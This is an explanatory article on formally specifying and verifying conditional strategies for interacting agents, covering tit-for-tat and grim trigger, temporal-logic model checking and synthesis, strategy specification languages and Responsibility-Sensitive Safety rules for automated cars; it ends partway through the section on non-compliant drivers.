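# Formal Specification of Conditional Strategies for Multi-Agent AI Systems

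## What a conditional strategy is and what it means to verify one

A conditional strategy is a strategy whose prescribed action depends on another agent's past moves, strategy, goal or program. "Cooperate if the other agent will cooperate" is the standard example. People often use such rules in contracts, treaties and traffic, and usually manage without specifying exactly what the "if" refers to. Designers of software agents that interact with other people's agents must be more precise, because a machine has to execute the rule and, ideally, a second machine has to check it. Game theory explains what a strategy is and when an agent has reason to keep to one, while logic and computer science provide languages for writing strategies down and algorithms for checking them.

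### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose choice labels the row.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
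|---|---|---|
| Agent plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other agent does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

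Now let the same two agents play round after round without end. A history is the finite sequence of moves so far, and a strategy is a function from histories to actions. The economist Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes it as a plan conditional on every possible history, and "every" matters here: a strategy also covers histories that the agent's own play will never produce. Nobody can write out an infinite table of histories, so Rubinstein represents strategies as Moore machines. Such a machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that takes the current state and the other agent's latest move to the next state. Two famous strategies need only two states each:

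| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if other plays C | Next state if other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperating (start) | C | Cooperating | Punishing |
| Tit-for-tat | Punishing | D | Cooperating | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Cooperating (start) | C | Cooperating | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Punishing | D | Punishing | Punishing |

The machines differ in one entry. Tit-for-tat forgives and grim trigger never does.

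Whether grim trigger is an equilibrium depends on how much the agents value later rounds. A payoff one round later counts δ times as much as a payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Two grim triggers cooperate forever, and each earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects earns 5 once and then at most 1 per round, for a total of at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

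With a temptation payoff of 5, tit-for-tat requires more patience because it forgives. An agent can defect once, accept 0 in the next round, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds it gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3δ, so deterring a single defection requires δ ≥ 2/3. The course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* work through both strategies with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the two thresholds coincide at 1/2 only because of those payoffs.

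Nash equilibrium tests a strategy only along the play that the strategy actually produces. Suppose one of two grim triggers defects by mistake. The other machine starts punishing, but the erring agent's machine tracks only the other agent's moves, so it cooperates for one more round and earns 0 where defection would have earned 1. The notes repair this by letting a defection by either agent send both machines into the punishing state. The repaired pair is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium after every history, including those that only mistakes produce, again for δ ≥ 1/2. With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect for any δ. After a round of mutual defection, following the rule beats cooperating unilaterally only if δ ≤ 1/4, which is incompatible with the δ ≥ 2/3 required above.

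Grim trigger is one of many trigger strategies, which follow an agreed course until another agent deviates and then punish. The folk theorem describes the payoffs that such strategies can sustain. If the agents are patient enough, some equilibrium yields any pair of average payoffs that a pattern of play can produce and that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff (in the prisoner's dilemma, more than 1). Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version for discounted payoffs in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). The theorem covers permanent cooperation, but it also covers an arrangement in which one agent defects every fourth round while the other keeps cooperating, for averages of about 3.5 and 2.25. Because it allows such different outcomes, the theorem is little help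 in deciding which conditional strategy to write.

Rubinstein also considered agents that prefer, at equal payoff, a machine with fewer states. Two grim triggers playing each other never enter their punishing states, so either agent can delete that state and lose nothing, but doing so removes the threat that sustained cooperation. Rubinstein proved that permanent mutual cooperation cannot be a solution of this version of the game. He called his measure of complexity naive, but the problem for verification doesn't depend on it. Two grim triggers make exactly the same moves as two unconditional cooperators, so an observer cannot tell the pairs apart by watching them play. To verify that a strategy is conditional, one has to inspect the machine or defect against it and see how it responds.

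### What the condition can refer to

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both condition on observed moves, which requires nothing beyond a memory of past play. Other conditions require more.

The condition in a rule such as "cooperate if the other agent never defects first" refers to the other agent's whole strategy. No finite history can establish that the condition holds, because an agent that has cooperated for ninety-nine rounds may still plan to defect in round one hundred.

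A condition can instead refer to the other agent's goal. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) models a goal as a property that a run of the system either has or lacks, and an agent prefers the runs that have it. Many strategies can serve one goal, so an agent that knows only the other's goal must still work out what the other will do, usually by assuming that it acts rationally.

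The condition can also refer to program text. Suppose each agent submits a program that can read the other's source code, a setting that *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces to Howard (1988) and Tennenholtz (2004). An agent can then submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate even in a single round, and neither agent gains by submitting anything else. This is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which agents choose such programs. Comparing texts is easy for a computer but very brittle because, as Howard noticed, a few extra spaces make a program count as different. Comparing behaviour would avoid this problem, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

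Conditions on past moves are convenient because the other agent has already moved by the time the condition has to be checked. When agents choose simultaneously, neither choice comes first. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study conditions on simultaneous choices by defining a strategy as a function from the other agent's action to one's own, so "I go on vacation if you go" counts as a strategy.

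If both agents in a prisoner's dilemma follow the rule "I cooperate exactly if you cooperate", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which occurs. If the second agent's rule is instead "I cooperate exactly if you defect", no outcome satisfies both rules. The second agent breaks its rule if both cooperate or both defect, and the first agent breaks its rule if only one cooperates.

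Bastianello and Ismail deal with this circularity by convention. If one consistent outcome is at least as good for everyone as any other, as mutual cooperation is for the two matching rules, it counts as agreed. Otherwise all agents receive the worst payoff in the game. They prove that in a two-agent game an outcome can arise in equilibrium exactly when it gives each agent at least what that agent can guarantee itself, so cooperation becomes possible without repetition. But this result depends heavily on the convention. With four or more agents, the convention supports every outcome, because any lone deviation can trigger the penalty for everyone. It also requires something outside the strategies, such as a computer or a trusted third party, to read the rules and impose the result. Van der Hoek and colleagues address the same circularity for programs by asking which outcomes every agent's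 conditions justify.

### Writing the condition as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 as a language for specifying programs, describes infinite runs. A run is a sequence of moments, with certain basic facts true at each. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" LTL adds four operators: X ("at the next moment"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The rule "whenever the other agent requests, I grant at the next step" becomes

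G(request → X grant).

A run with a request at moment 4 and no grant at moment 5 violates the formula. A run without requests satisfies it trivially.

A strategy conforms to a specification, written as a formula, if every run it can produce, against every possible behaviour of the other agent, satisfies the formula. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let *reciprocate* be the formula "I cooperate now, and G(other cooperates → X I cooperate)", and let *punish* be "G(other defects → X I defect)". Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both conform to *reciprocate*. Grim trigger does not, because it keeps defecting after a defector has returned to cooperation. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional defection all conform to *punish*. Each formula therefore permits a set of strategies, which may include some that ignore the other agent.

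An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so it can refer to the other agent's moves but not to what that agent would have done had play gone differently. This limit matters for any strategy more sophisticated than tit-for-tat.

### Checking a strategy and constructing one

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a finite model satisfies a formula. To check grim trigger against *reciprocate*, one combines the two-state machine with an opponent that can make any move in any round, and the algorithm searches for a run that violates the formula. It finds one in which the opponent defects once, then cooperates, and grim trigger still defects. Most practical tools return such a counterexample, which is often more useful than the yes-or-no answer. That answer applies only to the model, and a real agent may behave differently.

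A synthesis algorithm is given only the formula and must either construct a strategy that satisfies it or show that none exists. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* presents this as a game between the system, which wins if the formula is satisfied, and an environment, which wins if it is violated. A winning strategy for the system is therefore a program that satisfies the formula.

Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter that controls two clients' access to a shared resource. It must eventually answer every request with a grant and must never grant to both clients at once. Finkbeiner points out that a valid solution is to ignore the requests and alternate between the clients forever. This strategy is unconditional even though the specification is conditional, so a designer who wants the agent to respond to the other agent has to write that requirement into the formula.

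The two tasks require very different amounts of computation, which computer scientists describe using complexity classes. A computer can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but no known method always finds an answer quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Van der Hoek and colleagues showed that deciding whether a group of agents with mutually conditional strategies has any outcome that fits their conditions is NP-complete.

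LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. However, Wooldridge and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the model and exponential only in the length of the formula. Formulas are often short, so the problem is often more manageable than its complexity class suggests.

LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in time doubly exponential in the size of the input. A quantity like 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion at n = 5 and about 18 quintillion at n = 6. Finkbeiner explains where the two exponentials come from. The algorithm first turns the formula into an automaton that reads a run and tracks which obligations are still open, which can take exponentially many states. This automaton may guess how the run will continue, which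 an agent in play cannot do, so before solving the game the algorithm must convert it into one that never guesses. This conversion adds the second exponential. Synthesis is harder still for several agents that each see different inputs. The general problem is undecidable even for two independent processes, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

These are worst cases, and working tools exist. *SemML 2.0* (2026) reports that tools built on recent advances in automata methods have won the LTL tracks of the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP since 2018. The subtitle of *Natural Synthesis* (2026) claims that large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length, now outperform such tools. A language model's proposal is not guaranteed to be correct, but a model checker can test it, which takes less computation than synthesis.

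### Combining two specifications

In the simplest case, composing two specifications for the same agent means joining them with "and", so the agent's strategy must be in both permitted sets. For example, tit-for-tat is the only strategy that satisfies both *reciprocate* and *punish*.

Solving each part of a specification separately does not generally produce a strategy that conforms to the whole. An algorithm might return unconditional cooperation when given only *reciprocate* and unconditional defection when given only *punish*. Each answer is correct for its own part, but neither strategy conforms to both.

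Sometimes no strategy satisfies a specification. For example, the arbiter might be required to grant each request by client 1 at the very next step, to do the same for client 2, and never to issue two grants at once. Any two of these three requirements are compatible, but all three cannot be met if both clients make a request at the same moment. In the terminology of Tripakis's *Controller synthesis*, the combined formula is satisfiable, because it holds in some run, namely one where the clients never make requests simultaneously. It is not realizable, because no strategy can make it true whatever the clients do. Checking that a specification is free of contradiction is therefore not enough for an agent that does not control the others.

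*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) studies an agent that receives a new goal while carrying out an old one, with both goals written in LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite runs. The agent has to abandon its current strategy and synthesize a new one for the new goal and what remains of the old one. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, but exploiting the structure of a conjunction can still help in practice. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) tested a prototype that works through a specification part by part. On 3,380 problems from the literature, the prototype outperformed four leading tools.

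Composing specifications across agents is different because each agent chooses its own strategy and each agent's rule refers to the other. For example, two agents might both be given *punish* and the second half of *reciprocate*, without the clause about cooperating in the first round. If both happen to defect in that round, they will defect forever while conforming perfectly to their specifications.

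## Rules for responding to an opponent's apparent strategy

The formulas *reciprocate* and *punish* prescribe replies to single moves, but in a long game an agent often wants to respond to how its opponent seems to be playing overall. The computer scientists R. Ramanujam and Sunil Simon developed a language for such rules in a series of papers that began in 2006. *Structured strategies in games on graphs* describes the language's central operator as meaning "if the opponent is apparently playing a strategy π then play σ".

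The agent sees only the moves so far, which many different strategies could have produced, so the opponent's strategy is only apparent. Both π and σ are therefore strategy specifications, each permitting a set of strategies. In *A logical structure for strategies*, Ramanujam and Simon compare them to chess heuristics such as "If a pawn can attack two pieces at once, make that move", which is useful even though it doesn't specify a move for most positions. Their example of a response comes from the sabotage game, in which Runner moves along the edges of a graph towards a goal and Blocker deletes one edge after each step. If Blocker has so far always deleted an edge at Runner's current node, Runner responds by moving to nodes that have several edges.

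### Five constructs

Two agents move a token around a finite graph, the arena. Each position belongs to one agent, which chooses the next move there. Positions also have observables, basic facts that hold or fail at them. A test ψ combines observables with "not", "or" and "once", where "once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier position. The grammar has five forms:

| Form | Meaning | Moves allowed when it is the agent's turn |
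|---|---|---|
| null | No constraint | All |
| [ψ ↦ a] | When ψ holds, play a | Only a if ψ holds, otherwise all |
| σ₁ + σ₂ | Choice | Every move that σ₁ or σ₂ allows |
| σ₁ · σ₂ | Conjunction | Every move that σ₁ and σ₂ both allow |
| π ⇒ σ | Response | The moves σ allows, if π allowed every move the opponent has made; otherwise all |

A strategy conforms to a specification if it picks an allowed move at every position where the agent has to move. In a response, π is a specification for the opponent, written in the same grammar but using only observables that both agents can check. π may itself contain a response, so an agent can respond to how its opponent responds to it.

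The last row follows the table of allowed moves in Ramanujam and Simon. Their earlier definition of the response operator, read literally, would bind the agent as soon as the opponent had made one conforming move, but their table and automaton both require all the opponent's past moves to conform.

Conjunction can leave an agent with no allowed move. For example, [true ↦ C] · [true ↦ D] requires an agent to cooperate and defect at once. For responses, Ramanujam and Simon show that π₁ ⇒ (π₂ ⇒ σ) allows the same moves as (π₁ · π₂) ⇒ σ, and that a response to π distributes over choice and conjunction. Every specification therefore reduces to choices and conjunctions of rules of the form "if the opponent has kept to π and ψ holds, play a".

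### Writing grim trigger and tit-for-tat

The arena requires agents to take turns, so let the opponent move first in each round of the prisoner's dilemma and the agent reply. Let the observable d hold at exactly those positions that a defection by the opponent leads to. Let π be the opponent's specification [true ↦ C], to which an opponent conforms only if it always cooperates. A first attempt at grim trigger is

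π ⇒ [true ↦ C].

As long as the opponent has cooperated, this allows only C. After the first defection it allows both moves, because the condition has failed and the specification then imposes nothing. Unconditional cooperation conforms to it, and so does tit-for-tat. The threat is missing, and a second rule has to add it:

(π ⇒ [true ↦ C]) · [once d ↦ D].

The first part allows only C until a defection occurs, and the second allows only D afterward. Each part allows any move the rest of the time. Together they allow exactly one move at every turn, so grim trigger is the only strategy that conforms to both.

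Grim trigger needs a test whose value changes when the opponent defects, however the response operator is used. If the tests in the agent's own rules never change value, each rule [ψ ↦ a] allows the same moves at every turn, and a response can only switch from constraining the agent to leaving it free. Choice and conjunction cannot reverse this, so the set of allowed moves can grow during play but never shrink. Grim trigger has to switch from allowing only C to allowing only D, which removes C from the set.

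A response can prescribe punishment if its writer can describe the offence as a pattern that the opponent has kept to. In an example by Ramanujam and Simon, player 1 opens with a or b, and player 2 later chooses between x, which ends the game, and y, which continues it. Player 2's specification combines two responses, playing x if player 1 opened with b and y if player 1 opened with a. This works because the offence, opening with b, can occur only once and at a known position, whereas a defection in a repeated game can come in any round, after any amount of cooperation. The language also allows threats that are not credible. Playing x after b gives player 2 its worst outcome, so a subgame perfect equilibrium would exclude it, but the specification is still well formed.

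The direct way to write punishment would be to negate π, but Ramanujam and Simon leave negation out for two reasons. The first is that specifications are partial, so it is not obvious what their negation should mean. If negation exchanged allowed and forbidden moves, the negation of [ψ ↦ a] would allow no move wherever ψ is false. The second is that a response to a negated π would have to mean "if the opponent has violated π in the past, play σ", which they call "rather unnatural". This is surprising, since every trigger strategy in game theory has that form. The omission matters little in the arena above, because tests may contain "not" and "once" and the positions record each defection. It matters more in an arena where C and D lead to the same position, because no test can detect a defection there. The response operator still can, because it checks moves.

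Tit-for-tat depends even more on what the positions record. It needs the opponent's last move, and the tests have no operator for "at the previous position". The condition "once d" is no substitute because it stays true forever after a single defection. In the arena above, however, the agent always moves immediately after the opponent, and d holds exactly when the opponent has just defected. Tit-for-tat is then simply

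[d ↦ D] · [not d ↦ C].

Without such a record, the language cannot express tit-for-tat, which has to keep returning from defection to cooperation. A designer can always split positions so that they record the last move, but this makes the arena larger. Adding a "previous" operator would also work and would need only a little extra memory. Ramanujam and Simon's method allows such additions because it applies to any specifications that an algorithm can turn into automata.

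### From specifications to automata

These machines, which Ramanujam and Simon call advice automata, resemble Rubinstein's Moore machines. Unlike a Moore machine, an advice automaton may have several starting states and several possible next states, so one automaton can accept many strategies. It accepts a strategy if some run outputs exactly the strategy's moves.

The translation works from the smallest parts of a specification outwards:

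1. For [ψ ↦ a], the state records which parts of ψ currently hold, including which "once" conditions have come true. The automaton outputs a when ψ holds and an arbitrary guessed move when it does not.
2. For a conjunction, the product of the two automata runs both side by side and requires them to output the same move.
3. For a choice, the union places the two automata next to each other. A run starts in one of them and stays there.
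4. For a response, the product of the automata for π and σ follows the advice for σ while the opponent's moves match π. The first mismatch sends it to a "free" state, where any move is acceptable, and it never leaves.

For grim trigger, this produces two relevant situations, which are the cooperating and punishing states of the Moore machine. In the cooperating state, the opponent has never defected and the output is C. In the punishing state, "once d" holds, the response is in its free state, and the output is D.

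Two steps of the translation, read literally, do not match the table of allowed moves. Under [true ↦ C] + [true ↦ D], the table lets an agent cooperate in one round and defect in the next, but the union accepts only permanent cooperation or permanent defection, because a run cannot switch from one automaton to the other. In the response step, the automaton for π outputs a single guessed move even where π allows several, so an opponent that makes a different allowed move counts as a violator. Both problems disappear if each state outputs the whole set of allowed moves. The automaton then needs to track only which "once" conditions have come true and which responses the opponent has released the agent from. This takes finite memory, so the decidability results still hold.

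### What an algorithm can decide

The theory needs preferences to say that one response is better than another. Ramanujam and Simon rank each infinite play by the set of states that a finite automaton visits infinitely often while reading it. An agent can then prefer plays that settle into mutual cooperation to plays with infinitely many defections. The ranking cannot represent the discounted payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they take infinitely many values and the ranking has finitely many levels. The framework therefore cannot express the condition δ ≥ 1/2 for grim trigger.

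Given a game and a specification π for the opponent, Ramanujam and Simon prove that algorithms can solve three kinds of problem.

Verification checks whether a specification σ guarantees a given minimum outcome against every opponent that conforms to π. The first version requires at least one strategy conforming to σ to guarantee that outcome, and the second requires all of them to. The algorithm deletes every opponent move that π forbids from the arena, then searches what remains. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the minimum outcome is that play eventually settles into mutual cooperation, and π requires the opponent always to cooperate. The bare response π ⇒ [true ↦ C] then passes both versions. The specification null passes only the first, because it also permits permanent defection.

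The two versions also give two ways to compare specifications, by what their best strategy guarantees or by what all their strategies guarantee. Ramanujam and Simon suggest that a risk-averse player might prefer the second comparison. It is also the safer test for a designer who gives an agent a specification but doesn't control which conforming strategy the agent will use.

To check for a best response, the algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst until it finds one that the agent can guarantee against all opponents conforming to π. It then checks whether some strategy conforming to σ also guarantees that outcome. This is the best response of ordinary game theory when π permits only one strategy, but it becomes a worst-case notion when π permits many. An agent then gets no credit for exploiting a friendly opponent, even if it has good reason to expect one. Two specifications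 that pass the check against each other are therefore a Nash equilibrium only in this worst-case sense.

Synthesis constructs either a strategy that secures a given outcome against π, if one exists, or a best response to π. The result is an advice automaton with exactly one next state for each move, which an agent can execute directly. The automaton is not a specification in the original grammar, so a person who wants to read the strategy as a set of rules would still have to convert it.

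All of these guarantees apply only if the opponent conforms to π throughout. The theorem also establishes decidability but gives no running times. For the logic they build on the specifications, Ramanujam and Simon report that checking a formula takes time exponential in its length.

### Proving that a specification ensures a result

That logic contains the formula "σ ensures β", where β is a test on the current position and the past. The formula holds at a position if β is true there and at every later position that play can reach while the agent follows σ, whatever the opponent does. The agent must also always have an available move that σ allows. Because β must hold throughout play, a win at the end of a game is expressed by letting β be "if play has ended, the agent has won".

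Such a formula can distinguish grim trigger from the bare response π ⇒ [true ↦ C]. Let β be "if the agent has just cooperated, the opponent has never defected". Grim trigger ensures β, but the bare response does not, because it allows the agent to cooperate again after the opponent has defected.

Ramanujam and Simon's *Axioms for composite strategies* (2006) gives axioms and rules for deriving such formulas and proves them complete, meaning that they yield every formula that holds in all games. Several axioms restate the table of allowed moves. Under one of these, for example, π ⇒ σ allows a move exactly when σ allows it or the opponent has already violated π. Under another axiom, if "σ ensures β" holds now, then β holds now, and "σ ensures β" still holds after any move that σ allows the agent and after any move by the opponent.

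The most useful part is an induction rule. To prove that σ ensures β, one looks for a condition α that holds at the start and passes four checks, each of which concerns at most one move. For grim trigger, β itself can serve as α:

- α must imply β, which is immediate here.
- Every move that σ allows must preserve α. If the agent defects, it has not just cooperated, so α holds. If it cooperates, "once d" must be false, because otherwise grim trigger would have allowed only D.
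- Every move by the opponent must preserve α. After such a move the opponent was the last to act, so the agent has not just cooperated.
- σ must always leave the agent a move, and grim trigger always leaves exactly one.

These four checks cover infinitely many rounds and apply to any arena with the same labels, whereas a model checker would have to examine each arena separately. The hard part is generally finding α, which often has to be stronger than β.

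### Responding across a sequence of games

An agent that plays the same opponent repeatedly may want to use in a later game what it saw in an earlier one. *Dynamic Logic on Games with Structured Strategies* (Ramanujam and Simon, 2008) expresses this with pairs (g, σ), where g is a finite game tree and σ is a strategy specification for one of the players. The formula ⟨(g, σ)⟩α means that this player has a strategy in g that conforms to σ and makes α true at every end point. Pairs can be combined by sequence, choice and iteration, much as program statements can.

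A simplified version of their example has two games. In g₁, player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂, and player 2 answers with b₁ or b₂. In g₂, player 1 chooses x₁ or x₂, and player 2 again moves last. Player 1 wins if player 2 matches player 1's choice in g₁ (b₁ for a₁, b₂ for a₂) and player 1 then plays x₁ in g₂. Player 1 cannot force a win over the two games, because player 2 can refuse to match. But suppose player 2 follows a specification π in g₁ that requires matching, and player 1 follows the rule σ, "play x₁", in g₂. Then player 1 wins, so ⟨(g₁, π); (g₂, σ)⟩win₁ holds.

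When π permits more than one strategy, the formula requires only that *some* strategy of player 2 conforming to π leads to the good result. The dual, [(g₁, π)], covers every conforming strategy. It means that whichever one player 2 uses, some play by player 1 reaches an end point where the rest of the formula holds. In the example, π permits only one strategy, so the distinction makes no difference.

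Ramanujam and Simon concede that for two simple games an operator for the past would serve the same purpose. The main advantage comes from iteration, which lets an agent reason about an opponent that plays the same kind of strategy over an unlimited number of games. They give a complete set of axioms for this logic too, and satisfiability is decidable in nondeterministic double exponential time. In exchange, tests inside specifications can no longer use "once" and can refer only to the current position. The logic can also describe an agent that switches strategy between games, but they note that it does not explain why the agent would switch.

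### What the agent can see

Ramanujam and Simon say they restrict the model to two players for readability, and they expect the definitions to generalize. The other restrictions matter more. Agents move one at a time and have perfect information, meaning that each sees every move. A simultaneous choice therefore has to become a sequence in which the second agent sees what the first has done, which makes the single-round prisoner's dilemma a different game. Ramanujam and Simon acknowledge that perfect information does not hold in one of the applications that motivated the work, the signing of contracts on the web between parties who distrust each other.

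If an agent learns of a defection only two rounds later, the rule [d ↦ D] requires it to punish the defection before it knows about it. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, direct this criticism at the 2008 version of the language, whose conditions cover current facts and the opponent's past conformity but not knowledge. An agent can follow only a uniform strategy, which is one that prescribes the same action after any two histories the agent cannot tell apart.

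Duijf and Broersen write rules such as "if the agent knows that d, play D". They prove that an agent following a list of these rules plays a strategy equivalent to a uniform one, provided the agent knows that the list covers every situation and that it will always be able to follow the list. Conversely, they can express a uniform strategy as a list of rules only if it depends on the current state alone, and they expect that strategies with memory will require operators for the past. An agent may also follow a uniform strategy that secures its goal without knowing that the strategy does so, because the same strategy might fail from another state that looks identical to the agent.

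A list of rules may also recommend no move in some situations, or several at once. Zhang and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning about Game Strategies*, call a strategy complete if it recommends at least one move whenever the agent can act, and deterministic if it never recommends more than one. They write strategies in an extension of the Game Description Language, which researchers use to give the rules of unfamiliar games to game-playing programs. In one of their games, players take turns marking boxes in a row. For four boxes, the strategy of marking a box next to one you have already marked takes twelve entries as an explicit list of positions and moves, but only one formula in their language. This strategy is neither complete nor deterministic, since it recommends no box on the first move and sometimes recommends two later. Their basic language has no operator for the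 previous state, so tit-for-tat again works only if the state records the last move.

### Natural strategies

A rule-based strategy can be complete and still be too long for anyone to use or inspect. Work on natural strategies, a framework developed by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, limits the size of the rules. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, restate the definition. A natural strategy is an ordered list of conditions and actions, and the agent performs the action of the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, which supplies a default. If the state records whether the opponent defected in the last round, tit-for-tat is the list

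(d, D), (true, C).

The strategy's complexity is the number of symbols in its conditions, which is two here. For strategies with memory, the conditions are regular expressions that the sequence of past states has to match. Grim trigger plays D if the sequence matches "any states, then a state with d, then any states", and C otherwise. Patterns can also pick out the last state or the one before it, so they provide the "previous" operator that Ramanujam and Simon's tests lack.

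These strategies are defined for any number of agents, who move simultaneously. The usual question, taken from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), is whether a group of agents can bring about an outcome whatever the others do. With natural strategies, the question is whether the group can do so using rules of total complexity at most k.

Aruta and colleagues add a budget b, which each action draws on and agents cannot refill, and goals that can be satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1. The value of a goal is the highest degree of satisfaction that a strategy within this budget and of complexity at most k can guarantee on all the plays it permits. In one example, a carrier and a drone must reach a rescue zone without letting an adversary come too close to the carrier, with k = 2 and an energy budget of 5.

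The cost of model checking depends on whether the two bounds are fixed in advance:

| Case | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|
| k and b fixed | Polynomial time |
| A single question about what a group can achieve, with yes-or-no goals | NP-complete |
| k and b part of the input | Δ₂ᴾ-complete: among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers to NP questions |
| Strategies with memory | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |

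All four lie well below the doubly exponential time of LTL synthesis. The comparison is not quite fair, because the temporal goals here are simpler than arbitrary LTL formulas, but short rules also leave an algorithm far fewer candidates to search. Aruta and colleagues implemented their algorithms in VITAMIN, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems, and tested them on the drone scenario.

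The verification makes no assumption about how the other agents behave, so it considers every play that the group's rules permit, including plays in which the opponents act against their own interests. A natural strategy with memory can imitate the condition "if the opponent has kept to π" with a pattern over past states, provided that the states record the opponent's moves. The pattern may use up much of the complexity bound, and the model checker will still test the rule against opponents that violate π. A designer who wants a guarantee only against conforming opponents has to build that assumption into the goal or the model, or use a language such as Strategy Logic, whose formulas can refer directly to the other agents' strategies.

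## Rules for automated cars responding to other road users

No car in traffic can guarantee its safety against everything other drivers might do. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the vehicles around it from ramming it, and could only rule this out by staying parked. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to argue for a weaker aim, that an automated car should never *cause* a collision. The paper proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. The core of RSS is a conditional strategy in which the car carries out the "proper response", usually braking, if the distance to another vehicle becomes unsafe.

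The rules were meant to be provably safe because testing takes too long. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. Showing through test drives that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require starting again.

RSS formalizes five rules of careful driving: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

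### The safe distance

Suppose a car drives at speed v behind another at speed w. The rear car needs enough room to stop even after the worst sequence of events the rules allow. In that sequence the front car brakes at a rate B. The rear car accelerates at a rate a for a response time ρ, then brakes at a rate b, which is smaller than B. The minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)).

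Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²:

| Term | Distance | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| vρ, travelled before braking | 20 m | The rear driver starts braking within ρ |
| ½aρ², added by accelerating meanwhile | 1.5 m | The rear driver accelerates at no more than a |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b), braking from 23 m/s | 66.1 m | The rear driver brakes at b or harder |
| w²/(2B), subtracted | 25 m | The front driver brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse |

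The result is 62.6 m, or about three seconds of driving. When the car follows another, the first three rows describe what it must do, and only the last is an assumption about someone else. When it merges in front of another vehicle, it must leave enough room for the driver behind, and the first three rows become its assumptions about that driver.

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the cars have equal speeds, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

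A similar formula covers sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. A car closing in on another in its lane has to brake, while a car drifting towards one beside it has to stop drifting. The same positions and speeds can therefore require different responses, so the strategy needs some memory.

RSS permits any driving while the situation is safe. It is a specification rather than a single strategy, much like Ramanujam and Simon's [ψ ↦ a], which constrains an agent only when ψ holds. The safety test uses only current positions and speeds and the recent past, all of which the car can measure. Its constants contain assumptions about what the other driver will do next, which the car cannot check in advance.

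### Why no collision occurs if everyone complies

The proof is by induction. A car may set off only when the situation is safe. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the car begins its response at that moment, with a gap of exactly d, and the formula ensures that the response avoids a collision. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must wait for a safe situation before setting off. Each new stretch of driving therefore starts in a safe situation, so the same argument applies.

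For many cars, the proof treats each pair separately. Every vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. The car's only duty to the vehicles behind is to brake no harder than B, so it can still brake at b when it must. The combined duties therefore always leave the car a permitted action on a road where all lanes run in parallel, although conjunctions of duties do not guarantee one in general.

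Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues choose rules that don't give a car conflicting duties to its neighbours, so the car can check them one at a time. This takes far less computation than synthesizing a strategy for the whole scene. They point out that if a front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at once. Junctions need additional rules because duties defined along different routes can conflict.

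### When another driver does not comply

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 m, which leaves the rear car 82.6 m to stop. A rear car that accelerates for its full response time and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 87.6 m, so it hits the front car even though it followed every rule. Under RSS the front driver is responsible, even if they braked that hard because a child had run into the road.

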